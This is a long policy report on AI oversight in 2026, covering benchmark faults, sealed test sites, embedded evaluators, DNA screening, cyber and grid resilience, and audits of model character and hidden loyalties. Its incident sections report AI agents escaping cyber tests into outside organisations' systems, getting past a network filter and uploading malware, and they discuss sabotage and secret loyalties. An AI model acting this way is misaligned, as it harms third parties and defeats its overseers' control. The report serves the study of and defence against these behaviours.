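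METR's January revision was an audit of the same kind. METR removed or changed two in five of its 170 original tasks, dropping 15 and revising the definition or human completion time of another 53. Typical faults were confusing instructions, scoring errors and easy ways to cheat. With the repaired and enlarged suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

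Such faults matter most when models are strong. If 5 percent of the problems are broken, a model that scores 30 percent has still failed mainly on sound ones. But if a model scores 95 percent, all its failures may be on broken problems, and the test can't distinguish it from a better model. A useful safeguard is to pay people who didn't write the problems to solve a sample of them before a regulator relies on the scores.

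### Scores and real work

Even a sound test may be a poor measure of how useful a model is outside the test. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and results that software can check. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests select for well-defined work and that forecasts based on them greatly overestimate what AI does in practice.

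Naam's case relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the formula above (with b at 1) predicts success on about 93 percent of three-hour tasks. Part of the gap may arise because OpenAI's researchers used a mixture of models and knew things about their projects that the agents didn't. But the variation within OpenAI's data also supports Naam's argument, as agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

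METR reported a similar weakness in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So for now, building tests depends on scarce human experts.

METR is also trying a measure that depends less on finding ever longer tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which each participant had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups do the same task, nobody has to estimate how long it would take a person without AI. However, a single task is weak evidence about research in general,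 and METR presents the work as an unpolished note.

The objection that real work is messy applies to some dangerous capabilities more than others. Breaking into a computer has a clear result that can be checked quickly, so automated tests should measure skill at cyberattacks better than skill at AI research. A government with a small budget could reasonably rely on automatic scoring for cyberattacks and use its experts' time to test other capabilities.

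### Keeping agents inside the test

In a test of cyber ability, a model tries to attack a target, which should be simulated. In 2026, agents from two leading developers reached real systems instead. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic admitted Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed cyber tests and entered outside organisations' systems. The three incidents involved misconfigured tests going back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose them until 30 July (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

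Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation, and it may include minor incidents.

Small risks add up over a full evaluation. If an agent had a one-in-1,000 chance of getting out in each run, and runs were independent, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs would be

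1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Every run at a test site is exposed to the same flaws in the site, so a real site may have either no escapes or a great many. Checking the site before the first run is therefore more useful than watching each run closely, though a careful tester would do both.

A secure test site should start with no connection to the internet, since a filter that blocks known routes will miss unknown ones. Agents often need to download software, so the site can keep local copies of common packages, and it can simulate the websites and companies that a task requires. The developer will rarely let its model's weights leave its own computers, so an outside tester needs one connection to the model. That connection should carry only traffic to and from the model, and the traffic records should be kept on a machine that the agent cannot reach. Before each evaluation, people should try to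 break out of the site themselves. Someone on duty needs the authority to stop the test and a list of whom to call if an agent reaches a real system.

Sealing a site makes tests less realistic, because an agent that can't search the web may perform worse than one an attacker would use. Small evaluators would also struggle to build and staff a sealed site, but a government could build one and let several approved groups share it. This may be one of the more useful things the UK institute or CAISI could offer, and it would not require new powers over developers.

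### Evaluators inside the companies

A test of the finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no such test could have caught it. The developer's monitoring and its response to warnings also affect the risk, and an outsider who sees only the model can't examine them.

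On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators at the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks because banks know their own risks better than any outsider does.

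Negotiations over publication were difficult. On 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, two people told Reuters (published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* was published on 16 November.

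| Company | Evaluator | Scope and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with roughly the access of the company's own risk teams | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests and safeguards; access still limited | Early stage, more limited rights |
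| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, on whether models subvert control | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and a planned test of monitors | OpenAI promises public reporting |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |
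| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that METR's team has office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of models. The exclusion of model architecture matters most for safety, although Clubic notes that Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review when there is a strong enough reason.

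OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

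Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't provide the employee-level access that Altman promised. That seems right based on the published terms. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may explain publicly what it could not examine. OpenAI has accepted this condition, which is a useful safeguard because the public can at least find out if OpenAI refuses access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which Transluce's staff will work.

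Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Whichever account is right, employees may now be more careful about what they say, which would make private interviews more valuable. METR has asked developers to allow such interviews.

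In every case the company being evaluated chooses its evaluator. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became an assessor, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Nonprofits that use their own money avoid this conflict, but they still need the developer's goodwill to be invited back. A regulator could reduce that dependence by charging every developer a fee and assigning evaluators itself.

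Redactions can make an outside evaluation hard to check. METR's November study of Anthropic concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish an alarming conclusion, but readers who doubt it cannot check the evidence most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. A government body with security clearance could read the unredacted version and say whether it agrees.

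None of these evaluators can delay a model's release. METR warned against treating its June evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer, but warns that this may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions. Governments could give the findings some influence without running any tests themselves. A law could require the developer to send each evaluator's full report to a named official before release, and require that official to answer in writing, within a fixed number of days, whether the release may go ahead.

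## Strengthening defences against biological, cyber and infrastructure attacks

Tests and release rules apply to developers who cooperate, so they offer little protection against a model that a careless company publishes or a thief copies. Screening DNA orders, repairing software and installing hospital generators help defend against an attack, whether a developer, a country or a criminal is behind it. These measures also help against natural epidemics, ordinary hackers and storms, so the money isn't wasted if AGI comes late, and many of them are good candidates for no-regret measures.

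### Avoiding, defending and remedying

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this work "adaptation", which reduces the harm from a given AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They expect limits on models to weaken as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. Limits also block good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to medical researchers.

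In this framework, developers build a capability, it spreads, and someone uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that leads to wider damage. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus | Screen DNA orders | Clean indoor air, protective masks | Early detection, vaccines, treatment |
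| Attack on software | Prosecute attackers, catch intruders early | Find and repair flaws first | Restore from backups, compensate victims |
| Attack on the power grid | Keep controls off the internet | Require approval by hand for dangerous commands | Backup power, a practised restart |

Expected harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success, as in Anterola and colleagues' calculation for cyberattacks, so it helps to reduce all three. Halving each factor leaves one-eighth of the harm, whereas cutting only the chance of success by 80 percent leaves one-fifth. This assumes that the measures don't all fail for the same reason.

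### What AI did for laboratory novices

According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether AI also helps novices carry out laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

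The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main result was null, with four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completing the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. An analysis of all the tasks together, added after the results were known, estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

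The null result is weak evidence that AI gives no help. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may also have used the models poorly, as 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

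The trial was easier than a real attack because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and split the job into separate tasks, but harder because a real attacker could take more than eight weeks or already have some training. It is good evidence that the mid-2025 models, despite their high scores on written tests, did not make novices competent virologists, but weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 can help them.

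### Screening DNA orders

Whoever designs a dangerous virus still has to make it, and most routes require synthetic DNA or RNA, which laboratories usually order online. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes DNA, describes how a supplier screens these orders. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence.

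The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening modest. Gammack considers it a real burden that delays orders and sometimes loses sales, which may go to suppliers who skip screening. Careful companies therefore want a law that binds their competitors too. This gives them a commercial interest in regulation, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture by industry among the risks.

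Scientists showed in 2002 that they could build poliovirus from synthetic DNA. American policy since then has been a series of reactions, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, recount. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its main rules:

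- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
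- Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its biggest gap is that it does not cover privately funded buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, includes further criticisms from American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could assemble a dangerous sequence from pieces too short to trigger screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories; it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

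How much screening is enough is disputed. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that about 80 percent of commercial suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, provided attackers can't tell which ones don't. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which published that plan, also wants 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Suppose that four in five suppliers screen and nine in ten of those would catch a particular order. An attacker who picks one supplier at random gets through with probability

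1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

An attacker who knows which supplier doesn't screen can avoid screening every time. Protection therefore depends largely on keeping that information secret, which the new policy may make harder. Federally funded laboratories have to know which suppliers are certified, and knowing this makes it easier to guess which ones don't screen.

No country can meet the target alone, either. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. If none of them screened, perfect compliance everywhere else would cover only 66 percent of suppliers. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

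A nationwide US law on DNA screening has unusually wide support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for mandatory screening, though DNA suppliers, not AI companies, would bear most of the cost. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a similar House bill early in the next session.

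Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces, and that AI may help people disguise sequences. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. A founder or funder looking for a neglected project could start there.

### Catching and surviving an outbreak

If screening fails, the next defence is to detect the outbreak early. Infected people shed genetic material that ends up in sewage. Many countries already test wastewater for known viruses, which is cheap because the laboratory looks for a few chosen sequences. To find an unknown virus, the laboratory has to sequence everything in the sample and look for suspicious patterns, such as a fragment that becomes more common every week.

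The main obstacle is that very little of the material comes from any one virus. Suppose that when 1 percent of a city is infected, one fragment in 100 million belongs to the new virus. A billion fragments would include about ten from it. To get ten when only 0.1 percent of people are infected, the laboratory must sequence ten times as much. If infections double every five days, this buys

5 × log₂(10) ≈ 17 days

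Whether 17 days are worth the cost depends on how officials use them. Without a response agreed in advance, officials could spend all 17 days arguing over whether the signal is real.

Protective equipment is useful from the first day of an outbreak, before there is a vaccine. American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted respirator, a mask that filters the air, cuts the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales to a tenth if it covers the nose and mouth. Planners can size a stockpile by multiplying the number of workers by the equipment each uses per week and the number of weeks until factories catch up with demand.

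In this example, a country has 60 million people, of whom 6 million must work in person to supply food, power, water and medical care. Factories need 26 weeks to catch up with demand. Each worker uses either two disposable respirators per shift, for five shifts a week, or one reusable respirator with six sets of filters. These figures, and the prices and shelf lives below, are assumptions.

| | Disposable | Reusable |
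|---|---|---|
| Needed per worker | 260 masks at $0.75 | One mask at $30, six filter sets at $10 |
| Cost per worker | $195 | $90 |
| Cost of the stockpile | $1.17 billion | $540 million |
| Shelf life | 5 years | 10 years |
| Cost per year | $234 million | $54 million |

The stockpile of reusable respirators costs about 90 cents per resident a year, excluding storage and fitting. Disposables would be cheaper to buy if the stockpile had to last less than about six weeks. The obstacle is political, because the spending has no visible benefit until a disaster. The American national stockpile released about 85 million respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

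Far-ultraviolet light could protect people who aren't wearing protective equipment. Light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres inactivates airborne viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layer of dead skin or the tear film of the eye. In 2022, Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Five lamps cut the steady level of live bacteria by 98.4 percent, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour.

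Lamps are already on sale. At an assumed $1,000 each, putting five in every room of a 40-classroom school would cost $200,000 before installation. But there is still limited evidence that they prevent infections in ordinary buildings, and people also catch diseases in places without lamps. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation. A large trial in schools or care homes would probably help the technology more now than a subsidy.

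### Repairing software before attackers strike

AI's ability to attack computers rose quickly in 2026, when models first completed the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use as a threshold. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws, and OpenAI reported that its researchers did this in Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber.

The AI searches the code for flaws, triggers a suspected flaw to prove that it is real, writes a fix and tests whether the program still works. The program's maintainers then review and publish the fix, and users install it. The American agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to automate the early steps. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

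At that price, people become the bottleneck. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software and may not be able to review so many reports. Users are even slower to install fixes. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack 59 days before the attack began in May 2017, yet the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

A fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. If half the remaining users install the fix every h days, the share still exposed after t days is

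0.5^(t/h)

| Attackers ready after | Half install every 30 days | Half install every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% exposed | 2% exposed |
| 10 days | 79% exposed | 25% exposed |
| 1 day | 98% exposed | 87% exposed |

Installing security patches faster helps greatly against attackers who need a month to exploit a flaw, but if AI lets them do it within a day, most users will be exposed even with faster patching. Defenders then need measures that work before anyone knows about a particular flaw, such as keeping critical machines off the internet or rewriting old code in safer languages, as the Great Refactor proposes.

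A head start for defenders would also help. If vetted defenders alone had a new model for 60 days and published their fixes on the first day, a quarter of slow-updating users would still be exposed when attackers got the model. This is optimistic because maintainers need time to review fixes, and attackers can study published fixes with older tools.

### Keeping power and water running

Some equipment can't be updated quickly. Industrial controllers often stay in service for decades, and installing a fix may mean stopping the plant. Operators therefore need to be able to run the plant without trusting its computers.

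In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, switched to manual control and restored power within about six hours. A more automated grid might have had too few people who still knew how to run it by hand. Maintaining that skill takes staff time and regular practice, which are easy to cut from a budget.

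Restarting a whole grid is harder because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a station that can start alone, often a hydroelectric one, and send its power along a line to start a larger station. They then reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand in balance so that the grid doesn't collapse again. After the blackout of April 2025, Spain restored its transmission network in about 16 hours, with help from France and Morocco.

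No attacker was interfering with that recovery. An attacker still inside the control systems could undo each step, and one who destroyed large transformers could cause a much longer blackout, since replacements can take more than a year to arrive. Shared spare transformers are expensive, but they address this delay, which practice cannot remove.

Crews also need to talk to each other while they restart the grid. Backup batteries at mobile phone masts often last only hours. Radios and satellite phones with their own power are an inexpensive alternative if staff use them regularly and have the numbers on paper.

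Water systems need power to pump and treat water. Storage tanks may cover the first day, and staff can open valves and add chemicals by hand if they have practised. A utility whose essential pumps draw 500 kilowatts would burn roughly 3,300 litres of diesel a day in a generator. To run for three days, it would need to store about 10,000 litres on site, since fuel suppliers may have no power for their own pumps.

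Backups fail together if they depend on the same network, supplier or AI system. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems so complex that nobody can foresee how failures will combine, and so tightly linked that nobody can intervene in time. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems faster and more interconnected. Manual operation loosens those links but is less efficient.

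Gruetzemacher would go further and build protections that even a superintelligent system could not get around by persuasion or ingenuity. Examples are physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and robots whose hardware will not operate without cryptographic authorisation. These are meant to make an otherwise irreversible loss of control reversible, though extremely damaging to reverse. They would work only if people found every other route the AI could take, including persuading someone to operate the controls. His priorities for surviving a shutdown are food, medicines and backup power.

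### Can resilience replace limits on AI?

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few holders. They say such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power, deny defenders the tools they need, and leave society fragile if one of the holders fails. Their best example is email fraud. A model often lacks the context to distinguish a request for a fraudulent email from one for a marketing email, but email filters and browsers can detect how the email is used and block fraud.

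Gruetzemacher also argues that governments can protect power and food supplies now, whereas a pause in AI development needs agreement from companies and rival states.

Critics answer that attackers need to succeed only once. ChinaTalk notes that biosecurity can work 99.9 percent of the time and still fail catastrophically if a competent attacker finds the gap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions normally learn by trial and error, which may be too slow during rapid technological change. It took 24 years after poliovirus was synthesised for the United States to adopt a screening rule with penalties, and that rule still leaves out private buyers.

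Resilience seems able to replace limits more fully for some threats than for others. A software maker can send one fix to every user, and most software failures are survivable, so defenders can learn from them. This applies to the email example and to much ordinary cybercrime. In a pandemic, a new virus spreads by itself, while masks, lamps and vaccines have to reach people one at a time, and a single failure could kill millions before anyone learns from it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience over limits is therefore much weaker for engineered pandemics, at least until better defences exist.

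Bernardi and colleagues treat limits and adaptation as complements, and recommend releasing models in stages to give society time to adapt. Limits can therefore be useful even if they eventually fail. A year's delay in the spread of a dangerous biological capability is much more useful if governments spend it stockpiling supplies and securing DNA synthesis machines than if they do nothing. How long the limits last should also depend on what defenders have achieved. If Sentinel Bio met its 2030 targets and outside testers confirmed it, the case for restricting models' help with virology would be weaker than it is now, when there may be nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesis machines.

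## Founding new organisations and building AI tools for judgement

Benchtop DNA machines are one of many problems that need someone to work on them full-time. Forethought's March 2026 list consists mostly of organisations to found and AI tools to build. Two of its eight projects, tools for coordination and a coalition of scientists, have more to do with agreements on limits. A small team could start any of the other six without waiting for rival developers or states to agree.

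The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, shows roughly what founding an organisation can cost. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, launched it in January 2026. It had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

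The table lists a possible first-year product for each project and a result that would justify continuing. The results in the right-hand column are only suggestions, since Forethought's list doesn't include tests of success.

| Project | First-year product | Result that would justify a second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI character evaluation | Public tests of several models against their developers' rules | A developer changes its model or its rules because of a finding |
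| Checks for sabotage and hidden loyalties | An audit method, tried on models with planted faults | Auditors find most faults without knowing what to look for |
| Deals with AIs | One small deal, with a third party holding the payment | Outsiders confirm that the AI's side received what it was promised |
| Strategic reasoning | Several thousand expert ratings of arguments | Models that learn from the ratings judge new topics better |
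| Public reasoning | Scored predictions by 50 well-known commentators | Commentators start to state probabilities |
| Space governance | A study of whether space will matter early | The study settles whether to expand or close |

One reader of Forethought's newsletter dismissed the list as "prepper level stuff". Founders who propose deals with AIs or rules for other star systems can expect that reaction often. Character tests and public track records are easier to defend because they would be useful with today's AI.

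### Testing AI character against published rules

Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* defines an AI system's character as the stable dispositions that shape how it handles ambiguous or ethically significant situations. Human character has sometimes decided historical events. In 1991, Soviet coup plotters ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering, but the commanders refused and the coup collapsed. If AI systems take over such jobs, their developers will have determined in advance whether the systems refuse orders like these. Forethought imagines a general who tells an AI to make a new regiment loyal only to him. An AI that obeys every order not explicitly forbidden would comply unless someone had thought to forbid this one.

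Some developers publish a model specification, a statement of how their AI should behave. OpenAI has one, and Anthropic released an 84-page constitution in January 2026. Microsoft followed with a code of conduct on 14 September, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). The documents differ on important points. For example, Microsoft rejects the idea of AI welfare, while Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

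The companies admit that their models don't always comply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the specification as partly a target. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience in September that he could not promise that Claude would always follow its constitution. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation and uploaded malware to a public software library. This arguably broke one of the constitution's "hard constraints", Harvard Gazette reports.

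An independent tester would first break each specification into statements specific enough to check, such as "do not deceive the user about being an AI". It would then build situations that make each statement hard to follow, including long conversations, groups of AI systems working together, and high-stakes requests from people with authority. Finally, it would grade the results and publish them with a review of the specification.

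*SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) automates much of this. It extracts statements from a specification, generates prompts to test them, and has AI models judge the answers. In tests of 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements, it found inconsistencies of up to 20 percent, even when each developer's own model was the judge. This is good evidence that the basic method works, but a judge may share the blind spots of the model it grades, so people should check a sample of its verdicts.

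Testers should avoid giving models personality questionnaires. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a paper in which arbitrary answering habits, such as a tendency to agree, accounted for 81 to 90 percent of models' apparent personality, compared with 9 to 16 percent for people. A model's behaviour in realistic tasks should be much more informative.

Others have started on parts of this work. In May, Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which will test AI products for children and publish the results. Forethought is working on character evaluation. Developers publish some tests too, but Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds large gaps in them. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex covers actions that destroy data but doesn't clearly test whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. Chan also notes that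 two developers' tests may not be comparable even when they cover the same behaviour. An outside body could run the same test on every developer's models.

The scores will be hard to interpret. If a rule applies in 100 million conversations a day, a model that follows it 98 percent of the time breaks it two million times a day. That many failures may be tolerable for a rule about expressing uncertainty but disastrous for one about sexual content involving children.

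Some cases have no agreed right answer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's earlier constitution for leaving the AI to balance competing principles without making clear what Anthropic wanted when they conflicted. According to Lawfare, no independent body settles disputes over what Claude's constitution means. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* explains that Meta has such a body for its content rules, the Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals and issues rulings that set precedents. A character evaluator could convene a similar panel and publish rulings on ambiguous cases before any developer agreed to follow them.

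The main argument against the project is that character will matter little, because companies will build whatever sells, and users who want something else will rewrite the instructions, split up the task or retrain the model. Forethought takes this seriously but replies that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in character and all have customers. It adds that market pressure is weakest in rare situations such as a constitutional crisis, where one decision could matter enormously. This reply is convincing for models that a developer controls, but not for an open model that a plotter can retrain. It also suggests starting with rare and serious cases in which a company gets no useful feedback from customers.

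Chan warns that if outsiders publish scores, developers may make their rules vaguer or drop the ones their models break. An evaluator could discourage this by also grading each specification for clarity and coverage, so that a developer can't improve its overall result by promising less.

### Checking for sabotage and hidden loyalties

Character tests will probably miss anything that a developer has deliberately left out of its specification. One example is a hidden loyalty, which is a disposition to secretly serve some person, company or state. As Chan points out, nobody would disclose a hidden loyalty in a published specification. In a model that armies and ministries use, it could give one person enormous power. Sabotage is when a model deliberately does harmful or poor work while appearing to cooperate, for instance when it helps with safety research.

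The developer's leaders may not know about a model's hidden loyalty either. In July 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of xAI's Grok, and the model began making antisemitic comments. The public noticed because the comments were frequent. A loyalty that affected behaviour only in rare circumstances would be much harder to spot.

Forethought wants a new organisation, or a project within an existing one, to audit all leading models for sabotage. It also proposes testing whether a secretly loyal model could undermine the audit, because developers increasingly use AI to inspect AI. The organisation could focus on blind trials in its first year. One team would give research models harmless hidden tendencies, and a second team would search for them without knowing which models had any. The organisation could also inspect how a developer controls changes to its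 training data and instructions. This inspection doesn't depend on catching the model misbehaving.

To see how to read the results, suppose that 20 of 1,000 models have a hidden loyalty, and that an audit detects 80 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden loyalty | 16 | 4 |
| No hidden loyalty | 49 | 931 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, about one in four, so an alarm should start an investigation rather than settle it. A clean result lowers the chance of a hidden loyalty from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent. That reduction would be useful, but the 80 percent detection rate would come from tests on faults that researchers had planted, and a competent conspirator would probably hide a loyalty better than they did.

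Several groups already do related work, including Apollo Research and Goodfire in their assessments at OpenAI. AVERI helps set standards for audits but doesn't perform them, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with AVERI in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts would help in a search for hidden loyalties, because an insider could not prepare the model for them. MINT also reports that, from January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits. These audits will check compliance and may not cover hidden loyalties, but the requirement will create paying customers for competent auditors.

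The science may not be ready to meet that demand. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test settings. Hidden loyalties are an extreme case, because whoever planted one would try to keep it from appearing in any likely test.

Independence is an equally serious problem, since the people who grant access may be the ones the auditor should suspect. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, a group that represents evaluators. Its conditions would bar developers from owning an embedded evaluator, doing other significant business with it, or making payment depend on its findings.

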